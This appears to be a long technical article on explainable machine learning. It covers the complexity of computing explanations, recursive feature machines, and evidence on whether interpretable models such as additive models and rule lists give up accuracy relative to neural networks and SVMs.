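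- **Completion count:** if some inputs are fixed, how many of the ways to fill in the others lead to a given decision?

For a rejected loan application, the smallest change that would reverse the decision might be to have a steady job and no unpaid debts. The smallest set of facts sufficient for rejection might be a recent bankruptcy alone, if the bank rejects everyone who has one. The completion count gives the share of possible applicants with the same income and age whom the bank would accept.

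| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, proposed solutions are quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds a solution quickly. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can require a long search. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting the solutions to a problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe these classes differ in difficulty, but nobody has proved it.

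The linear case is easy because sorting the inputs replaces the search. Take the score

4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 3.5

for a case in which all four inputs are 1. The score is 4.5, so the decision is positive. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 4, changing x₂ lowers it by 3 and changing x₃ lowers it by 2, while changing x₄ raises it by 1. To find the smallest change, start with the largest reduction. Changing x₁ leaves 0.5, and changing x₂ as well gives −2.5, so the answer is two inputs.

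The same order gives the smallest sufficient set. If we fix only x₁, the worst values of the others give 4 − 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, so x₁ is not enough. Fixing x₂ too raises the worst score to 2.5, so two inputs are enough. With 20 inputs, this procedure tests at most 20 sets instead of about a million.

The procedure fails when inputs interact. Suppose a score is 3, changing x₁ lowers it by 2, and changing x₂ or x₃ alone does nothing, but changing both lowers it by 4. The smallest set of inputs that can flip the decision is then x₂ and x₃, which seem not to matter when tested one at a time. An algorithm that starts with x₁ will miss this pair, and in a large network the only safe method may be to try a huge number of sets. The smallest sufficient set is even harder to find, because one must also search through the values of the remaining inputs to confirm that none of them flips the decision.

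Sorting does not help with the completion count, even for a linear classifier. In the example, if x₁ is fixed at 1, seven of the eight ways to fill in the other inputs give a positive score. With many inputs, there are too many combinations to list. The tie between linear classifiers and networks in the table is a little misleading. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the count is quick if the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, and a good approximation is quick for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for networks.

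### Deep networks, global questions and realistic inputs

A few layers already make these questions hard, so these results do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty and showed that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof covers only networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, and it relies on another unproved assumption. It also requires a large difference in depth, so it does not separate 6 layers from 12.

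Linear models have less of an advantage when the explanation must be global, meaning that it holds in every possible case. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) looked for the smallest set of inputs that always fixes the decision, so that a bank, for example, would not need to record any others. This problem is coNP-complete for both linear classifiers and networks, which means that a counterexample can be checked quickly but ruling one out may take a long search. In a linear classifier, an input with a small weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the score close enough to zero, and there may be no quick way to find out whether such a combination exists.

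For networks and decision trees, the global set is easier to find than the local one. A single decision can have an enormous number of sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed. Bassan and colleagues prove that the model as a whole has only one such set, so removing unnecessary inputs one at a time, in any order, always finds it.

Linear models also become harder to explain when explanations must be realistic. The smallest change to a medical record that alters the classification might produce a record of an impossible patient. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) add a second model that detects unrealistic inputs, and consider only inputs that it accepts. If this detector is a neural network, finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient set becomes as hard for a linear classifier as for a neural network. Even with a linear detector, finding the smallest change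 is NP-complete, because the classifier and detector together can require choosing weights that add up to an exact total, which is a classic hard problem.

### Are interactions the cause?

A neural network can have curved effects and interactions, while a linear classifier has neither. Additive models help separate the two, because they allow curved effects but no interactions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each input has only a few possible values, finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time, even if every curve comes from a neural network. This is because one can compute each input's effect separately and then sort the inputs as before.

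Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues then allowed interactions in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). They proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is again as hard as for a general network, even if each interaction can involve only a fixed maximum number of inputs. The theorem guarantees this for some maximum, which may be higher than two. Interactions are therefore enough to make the problem hard, but an additive model made of networks, which has no interactions, can also be hard to explain if its inputs are continuous, because it may be hard to find the highest and lowest points of a single curve.

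The arrangement of the interactions matters as well as their number. If they link inputs only within small, separate groups, Refaeli and colleagues can treat each group like a single input. They tested this on nine datasets, allowing only small changes to the inputs outside the sufficient set. On data about credit applicants, the smallest sufficient set contained 31% of the inputs on average. Simpler methods that drop unnecessary inputs one at a time stopped at sets containing 55% or 66%, and took at least seven times as long.

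Refaeli and colleagues also varied how many inputs could interact in models of bicycle rental data. Accuracy was 0.916 with pairs, 0.918 with groups of up to three and 0.930 with groups of up to four. Their algorithm explained every case for the first two models but had much more trouble with the third, which brought most of the gain in accuracy.

### Where Gaussian SVMs fall

A linear SVM is a linear classifier, so the results for linear classifiers apply to it. Much less is known about SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys the known results for many types of model, but not for kernel SVMs.

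The most similar model in their survey is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the majority class of the most similar training examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that for inputs of 0 or 1, finding the smallest change that alters the decision is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as for networks. With continuous inputs and ordinary distance, the nearest case with a different decision can be found in polynomial time if the number of neighbours is fixed, but finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

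A Gaussian SVM with a large γ behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the squared distance between two cases is the number of inputs in which they differ, and each further difference divides their similarity by e^γ, which is about 1,100 when γ = 7. If such an SVM has 1,000 support vectors with equal weights and no offset, the nearest one outweighs all the others together, unless another is equally near. This suggests that the smallest change to the inputs that alters the prediction is hard to find for Gaussian SVMs too. It is not a proof, because training might never produce the SVMs for which the search is hard.

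Other work also gives no proof of NP-hardness for the Gaussian kernel. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, rewrite the SVM as a network with two hidden layers and ask whether any small change to a case can flip its decision. They call this "generally NP-hard", but the proof they cite is for the sigmoid kernel. Their method computes a lower bound on the score after any such change. If the bound stays on the right side of zero, the decision is safe, and otherwise the question remains open. *Dimensionality Reduction for General KDE Mode Finding* (2023) proves that a related problem, finding the highest point of a sum of kernels, is NP-hard for a box-shaped kernel, which is 1 within a certain distance and 0 beyond it. The proof does not extend to the Gaussian.

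Exact Shapley values for Gaussian SVMs are fast to compute, but they explain the model's score, not its decision. The two can differ greatly even when the inputs don't interact in the score. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 has no interactions, but if each input is 0 or 1, the score is positive only when both are 1, so each input's effect on the decision depends on the other. For additive models whose inputs have few possible values, Bassan and colleagues find that computing Shapley values takes polynomial time for the score but is #P-complete for the decision.

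### Easy to compute and easy to understand

These classes describe the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to explain nearest-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of inputs and thousands of training examples. The solvers answered even the NP-hard questions in under two minutes. For one image of a handwritten 4, the smallest change that turned it into a 9 involved 13 of its 784 pixels. These classifiers used only one neighbour, which makes sufficient sets easier to check.

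In theory, the problem remains hard even if a less than perfect answer is acceptable. Artelt and colleagues judge a change to the input by its size and by how close it brings the output to the desired value. They prove that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal change for every ReLU network, even with one hidden layer. Relaxing the question can even make it harder. For a decision tree, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), it is easy to find a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed, but this becomes NP-hard if the set only has to fix the decision with a certain probability.

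In practice, people often use quick methods that have no guarantees, and Artelt and colleagues note that the resulting explanations are often useful. They add that most of the theory assumes inputs with a limited number of values, and that little is known about continuous inputs.

The bigger limitation is that the computation needed to explain a model is a poor measure of how hard the model is for a person to understand. A linear model with 10,000 weights is easy to query, since a computer can sort the weights in a fraction of a second. But the smallest set of inputs sufficient to determine a prediction might contain 4,000 inputs, too many for anyone to keep in mind. A network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to a class of models that is computationally hard to query, yet a table with eight rows describes everything it does.

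## Can a kernel machine learn features as a network does and stay readable?

A designer usually fixes a kernel machine's features before training, while a network usually learns its own. But some extremely wide networks keep nearly the same features throughout training and so behave like kernel machines. A newer method lets kernel machines learn features from data, and it produces a matrix that people can inspect to see which inputs matter.

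### Very wide networks as kernel machines

Suppose a training step adjusts a network's weights to raise its output for patient A. The step also changes the output for patient B, by an amount that depends on how similarly the two outputs respond to the weights. The tangent kernel measures this similarity. It is the inner product of two lists, each containing the slope of the output with respect to every weight:

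k(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′)

For a linear score w·x, the slopes with respect to the weights w are the entries of x, so the tangent kernel is the inner product x·x′. Attribution methods use slopes with respect to the inputs instead.

In an ordinary network, the tangent kernel changes during training because the slopes depend on the weights. But the wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. If the starting weights are random and each layer's output is scaled down by the square root of its width, the kernel changes less during training as the width grows, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant. This fixed kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Training such a network to minimise squared error gives the same predictions as kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of kernels to the known answers.

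Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, extended this result to SVMs. They consider a network that learns with the SVM's own loss, including a penalty on large weights in the last layer. During training, its score for any case x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σ yᵢk(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples that are currently inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and C is the penalty for these violations. The first term shrinks the score towards zero. The second term pulls the score towards the class of each violating example, more strongly if the example is similar to x. An SVM trained by gradient descent follows the same equation with its own kernel. So if the network's tangent kernel stays fixed and both models start with the same scores, they end with the same scores.

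Chen and colleagues checked this on 128 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The outputs of a three-layer network with a width of 10,000 stayed close to those of the SVM throughout training, and wider networks matched it better.

In principle, the equivalence makes an infinitely wide network explainable by examples, because its score is a sum over training cases, but it does not show which inputs matter. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the neural tangent kernel depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them, so, like a Gaussian kernel, it does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

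The infinite-width limit also leaves out feature learning, which networks of practical width do during training. Chen and colleagues show that a finite network is approximately a kernel machine too, but its "kernel" depends on the whole training process. In general, this kernel isn't symmetric, so patient A can be more similar to B than B is to A.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) show that learning features can make a network more accurate on new data. They trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, but froze the first layer of one at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the network with the trained first layer made significantly fewer errors on new ones. After training, its first-layer weights emphasised the pixels where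 glasses appear.

### The recursive feature machine

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then built a kernel machine that learns a similar emphasis without a network. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) uses a matrix M to decide which differences between cases count:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Fit a kernel machine with the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_M), where the squared distance ‖x − x′‖²_M is (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).
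3. At each training case, calculate the slope of the fitted function in every input. Multiply each slope by every other slope and by itself, which gives a d × d table called the outer product. The average of these tables over all training cases is the new M:

   M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

4. Fit the kernel machine again with the new M, and repeat.

The kernel machine here is kernel regression, so unlike an SVM, it usually keeps a non-zero weight on every training example. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that users typically run at most ten rounds and keep the fit that predicts held-out cases best. Many versions take a root of M before using it.

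A small example shows how M singles out an input. Suppose the target is x₁ and the training data are the four cases in which x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.25 keeps the arithmetic simple.

The first fit gets all four cases right, but its output still varies with x₂, which is irrelevant. At (1,1) its slope is 0.58 in x₁ and −0.27 in x₂, because the fitted function falls back towards zero away from the training cases. The slopes have the same sizes at the other three cases. Squaring and averaging them gives 0.34 for x₁ and 0.07 for x₂ on the diagonal of M. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the product of the two slopes is positive in two cases and negative in the other two.

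With this M, a difference in x₂ counts for about a fifth as much as the same difference in x₁. The next fit therefore varies less with x₂, which shrinks its entry further:

| Fit | M entry for x₁ | M entry for x₂ | Prediction at (1,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.0000004 | 1.00 |

The correct prediction at (1,5) is 1. The first fit gives almost 0 because x₂ = 5 is far from anything in the training data. By the fourth fit, two cases that differ only in x₂ count as practically identical, so the model can predict the value at (1,5) from the value at (1,1).

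### Reading the matrix

The diagonal of M ranks the inputs by the fitted function's average squared slope in each one. This is the same sensitivity map that researchers compute for SVMs trained on brain scans. An RFM uses it to improve the model as well as to explain it. Pasternak (2025) points out in *K-Inverse-RFM* that if the fitted function does not depend on an input, that input's entire row and column in M are zero.

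The rest of the matrix shows combinations. Suppose the fitted function is x₁ − x₂. Its slopes are 1 and −1 everywhere, so

M = [ 1  −1 ; −1  1 ]

The two inputs rank equally on the diagonal. The function varies most along the leading eigenvector, which is proportional to (1,−1), so it depends on the difference between the inputs. The other eigenvector, (1,1), has an eigenvalue of zero because raising both inputs by the same amount doesn't change the function's value.

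M has the usual weaknesses of squared slopes. It depends on the units of the inputs, its diagonal doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, and it assigns importance to inputs that only cancel noise in other inputs.

### Does it learn the same features as a network?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the RFM because of a pattern they had found in networks. If W is the matrix of a trained network's first-layer weights, WᵀW shows which inputs, and combinations of inputs, that layer amplifies. Under their "neural feature ansatz" (an ansatz is an assumed form for an answer), WᵀW is proportional to the network's own average gradient outer product, which means that the network gives large first-layer weights to the inputs that most affect its output. They propose the same relationship for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's inputs.

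In four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. Across 121 datasets of ordinary measurements, the median correlation was above 0.85. For those datasets, the first-layer weights started near zero, and their starting values were subtracted before the comparison. Both choices make a close match easier.

These correlations compare a network with its own slopes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also compared the leading eigenvector of the RFM's M with that of the network's WᵀW, and found correlations above 0.99 in 12 face tasks. This is good evidence that both models emphasised the same main pattern of pixels, though we can infer little from it about the rest of the matrix.

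The average gradient outer product can also reveal that a network relies on a shortcut. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its matrix highlighted the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

Later work shows that the ansatz does not always hold. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version of it for networks without nonlinear functions, where WᵀW is proportional to the square root of the gradient matrix for two layers, the cube root for three, and so on. The paper also gives counterexamples with nonlinear functions, even for networks that fit their training data as closely as one likes. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different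 formula for the weights, derived from first principles. The RFM does not depend on the ansatz, since its M comes from the kernel machine's own slopes, but the ansatz was the main reason to expect the RFM to learn what a network learns.

### Learning modular arithmetic

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, compared kernel machines and neural networks on arithmetic with remainders. In addition modulo 61, for example, 40 + 30 = 9, because 70 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 61. The models receive each number as 61 inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so there are 122 inputs in all.

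Networks trained on such tasks often show "grokking", in which they fit the training examples perfectly but fail on new ones for a long time, then improve suddenly. The RFM did too. It fitted the training examples perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds before climbing rapidly to 100%. M changed gradually throughout, so it showed progress before test accuracy rose.

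For addition, the final M had diagonal stripes. The entry linking a value of the first number to a value of the second depended only on how the two values combined, wrapping around at 61. The first-layer weights of networks trained on the task also had stripes. To test whether the stripes were enough to learn the task, Mallinar and colleagues gave an ordinary Gaussian kernel a random matrix with the same striped structure. The kernel learned the task better than the RFM, which had to learn the structure from the data.

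The diagonal of M would have been useless here because all 122 inputs matter equally. For multiplication, even the full matrix had no visible pattern until Mallinar and colleagues reordered its rows and columns by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. Someone who did not know this would probably have been unable to read the matrix.

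### Accuracy on tables

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested the RFM on the 121 datasets of ordinary measurements. The ranks below are averages over the datasets in a comparison of 182 methods, where lower is better:

| Model | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 17.79 |
| Fixed Laplace kernel | 83.76% | 28.48 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% | 33.55 |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 33.52 |
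| Gaussian SVM | 81.81% | 37.50 |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 44.13 |

The RFM beat the Gaussian SVM by 3.6 percentage points. The fixed Laplace kernel that the RFM starts with was already 2 points ahead of the SVM, and learning M added the other 1.6. Learning M generally helped more on the larger datasets.

The neural tangent kernel, whose features are fixed, also beat the neural network by more than 3 points, so learning features does not guarantee better predictions on tables like these. The RFM took 40 minutes to run on all the datasets, while the networks took five hours.

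### When it finds the right inputs and when it fails

An RFM can find the relevant directions before it predicts well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* for inputs of 1 or −1 and a target that depends on a few weighted sums of them. If there are 100 inputs and the target is a cubic polynomial, a fixed kernel needs on the order of 100³, or a million, examples to predict accurately. But if the linear and quadratic parts of the target involve all the relevant directions, M can reveal them with somewhat more than 100², or 10,000, examples. The model can then concentrate on those directions and learn the rest of the target from far fewer examples than the fixed kernel needs.

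The proof requires the relevant directions to be spread over many inputs, so it does not cover a target that depends only on x₁. It also does not guarantee that a direction will be found early if the simple part of the target leaves that direction out.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a setting in which the relevant directions' share of the gradient matrix shrinks towards zero. Those directions could still stand out if the rest were spread thinly over many others. The result also assumes averaging the slopes over fresh cases, whereas an RFM normally reuses its training cases.

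*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear version of the RFM, M stays close in every round to the matrix that unlimited data would give. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

An RFM can fail to generalize when its training data are too regular. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained an RFM on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 7 + 7. It got none of the doubles right. When they removed one more sum at random from the training set, accuracy on the held-out sums rose to 98%.

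The reason is that the original training set contained every sum together with its mirror image, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. The RFM learned only that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged, which doesn't help with 7 + 7 because it is its own mirror image. Removing one sum broke the symmetry, but removing both members of mirrored pairs did not help. With another kernel, it took 200 random removals to reach 91%. The failure showed in M, which had noticeable stripes only where the swap would put them. Tomàs and colleagues could predict exactly which test sums an RFM starting from such a matrix would get right.

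RFMs also perform badly when some training labels are wrong. Pasternak trained RFMs and networks on modular arithmetic problems with up to 32% wrong answers. The networks stayed above 80% accuracy on the test problems, but at the highest noise level the RFM was 68 percentage points behind. A fixed Laplace kernel did very well when it used first-layer features from a network trained with 16% wrong answers. The weakness was therefore in how the RFM learned its features, and an M learned from such data may highlight the wrong features. Pasternak's modified RFM closed 64% of the gap on average.

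On ordinary tabular data, deliberate changes to the inputs often make RFMs misclassify them. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026), an attack of limited size reversed 71.6% of the RFM's correct classifications. Initializing M with the covariance of the inputs instead of the identity matrix lowered that share to 68.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%.

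### What a global matrix leaves unexplained

For tabular data, the RFM weakens the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Learning the matrix M makes a kernel machine more accurate on average, and M also shows which inputs and combinations of inputs the machine relies on. The case is weaker for images and text, because M can only stretch and rotate the inputs before a fixed kernel compares them, which corresponds to the first layer of a network. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) instead applies RFMs to activity inside language models, where the leading eigenvectors of M give directions for concepts such as harmfulness.

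Even for tables, M shows which directions matter but not how the model uses them. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the functions x₁x₂ and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 both have the identity matrix as their M, although the effect of each input depends on the other only in the first function.

M also hides differences between cases because it averages over all of them. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this in *xRFM* with a target that depends on inputs 1, 3 and 5 when input 0 is positive, and on inputs 9, 11 and 13 otherwise. A single M marks all seven inputs as relevant, although no prediction depends on more than four. The xRFM method first splits the data along the leading eigenvector of a preliminary M, then trains a separate RFM on each part. Here it splits on input 0 and finds the right three inputs on each side. xRFM also had the lowest overall error of 32 methods on a benchmark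 of 100 datasets with numerical targets.

Each part can still contain up to 60,000 cases, so its matrix does not explain why the model gave one patient a high score. That takes an attribution method, and learning M can rule out the fast exact methods for Shapley values. Those methods need a kernel that is a product of one factor per input. A Gaussian kernel has this form if M is diagonal, but a full M mixes the inputs inside the distance, which makes the matrix informative but prevents the kernel from being factored this way.

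## How much accuracy does an explainable model give up in practice?

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.) The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

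The warning came from another model, which was rule-based. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read it, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

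Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They assumed that the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as removing asthma from the inputs, so it alone would not have ruled the networks out. They were more worried about faults that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Good test results could not rule out such faults, because the test patients had received the same kind of care, so treating asthma as protective made the predictions more accurate.

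On a second dataset, the networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues returned to this dataset some twenty years later with an additive model that has interactions between a few pairs of inputs as well as one curve per input. A person can view the interactions as heat maps. The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and the model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. They also trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

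| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models combined) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

For pneumonia, the additive model with pairs had an AUC 0.014 higher than logistic regression, which is most of the neural networks' lead. Much of the gain seems to come from the shape of the additive model's curves. Doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for logistic regression, and when the additive model had to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

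The additive model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but it showed this in a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Two more graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

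The model for the second task, hospital returns, was harder to read because it had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. No one is likely to check them all. A doctor can still list the terms that contributed most to one patient's score, but a harmful pattern that affects other patients could go unnoticed.

### The trade-off chart and the case against it

Many publications on explainable AI contain a chart that ranks types of model by accuracy and explainability. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) combines several versions into one. The combined chart ranks deep neural networks as the most accurate, followed by ensembles such as random forests, SVMs, decision trees and linear regression. The order for explainability is the reverse.

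Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Rudin criticises a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. Rudin also doubts that a fair chart would compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

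Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin argues that complex and simple models often predict about equally well on such data once the inputs are properly prepared, but accepts that deep learning has brought large gains for images.

Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But by reading the models, the researchers found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions. A benchmark cannot measure this benefit because it tests every model on the same uncorrected data.

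Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- someone with more than three earlier offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the readable model had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS but a weaker one against neural networks, because COMPAS did not come from machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also remarks that standard machine-learning methods predict new arrests about as well as readable models do, which is more relevant to neural networks.

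A computer found the three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. By choosing λ, the user decides how much accuracy on the training data to give up for a shorter list. Finding the best list is a hard search problem in general, but it took less than a minute for the Broward County data.

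### Many equally accurate models

There is also a general reason to expect simple models to often do well. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test cases will typically be off by about one percentage point. Many different models can therefore be practically tied for first place, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin similarly argues that if a complex model can use a pattern, a readable model may be able to find and use it too.

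This makes a simple, accurate model likely in some cases but doesn't guarantee one. Even a very large set of accurate models may contain no simple ones if they all have to use the same complicated interaction. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn from a readable model. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), additive models with similar accuracy can show very different curves. The age curve a doctor sees may therefore be one of several that fit the data about equally well. It still shows exactly how that model uses age, so it is enough for finding a fault like the asthma rule, but it is weaker evidence about how age affects patients.

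Some philosophers argue that people don't always need to see inside a model. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, point out that scientists can trust an instrument such as a microscope without understanding how it works, if it has proved reliable. They argue that astronomers can use opaque models to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods independently check the results. In those cases, they see little need for explainable models.

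Their condition is reasonable, but the pneumonia researchers could not meet it. Testing whether asthmatics would do well without intensive care would have required doctors to withhold it from some of them. Reading the model was the safer way to find the error. Rudin's argument is mainly about decisions of this kind, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

### How medical students rated the models

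In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off as still contentious, partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability. Herm and colleagues had tried to measure interpretability by asking prospective users. They trained the chart's five types of model on two medical tasks, detecting heart disease from 13 measurements of each of 303 patients and detecting tumours in 3,762 brain scans.

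They then recruited medical students online. After they had removed careless answers, they had ratings from 100 students for the heart models and from 101 for the brain models. The students saw the kind of explanation that each model offers without any added method, such as a drawing of a decision tree, and rated it from 1 to 7. The table gives the average accuracy and the median rating:

| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: rating |
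|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| SVM (Gaussian kernel) | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |

For heart disease, the network was 2 points more accurate than the SVM, but this difference means little because the accuracy of both models varied by around 10 points between test subsets. Only linear regression was significantly worse than the others. For the brain scans, the network was 24 points more accurate than the SVM.

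The results for linear regression are suspiciously bad. It classified only 44.5% of the brain scans correctly, while answering "no tumour" every time would have classified about 55% correctly. On heart disease data, the additive kernel model that Duvenaud and colleagues tested was about 83% accurate. So a better simple model would probably have made the accuracy lost by using an explainable model look smaller, at least for heart disease.

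The students' ratings do not match the chart, which ranks linear regression as the most explainable model. The students preferred trees, and they rated random forests almost as highly as single trees, perhaps partly because they did not see all 100 trees in a forest. Herm and colleagues attribute the similar ratings of SVMs and linear regression to both models having a weight for each input. But an SVM with a Gaussian kernel has no such weights, so its rating probably does not reflect how the model worked.

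In a second experiment, 98 participants rated different explanations of the brain-scan network's predictions. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 6 when participants saw either the areas of the scan that had counted towards the prediction or similar scans with their predictions. A decision tree had received the same rating for heart disease, where the inputs were much simpler.

By this measure, a network can become as explainable as a tree without losing accuracy. However, the participants rated how good the explanations seemed, and an explanation can seem good but be wrong. They did not have to use the explanations to predict what the network would do or to catch a mistake.

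### Tables: a small gap

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give one of the clearer estimates of the price for tables. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and Gaussian SVMs, and compared them with a linear model and with an additive model without interactions. These are the average AUCs on the classification datasets:

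| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the four black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Sum of SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

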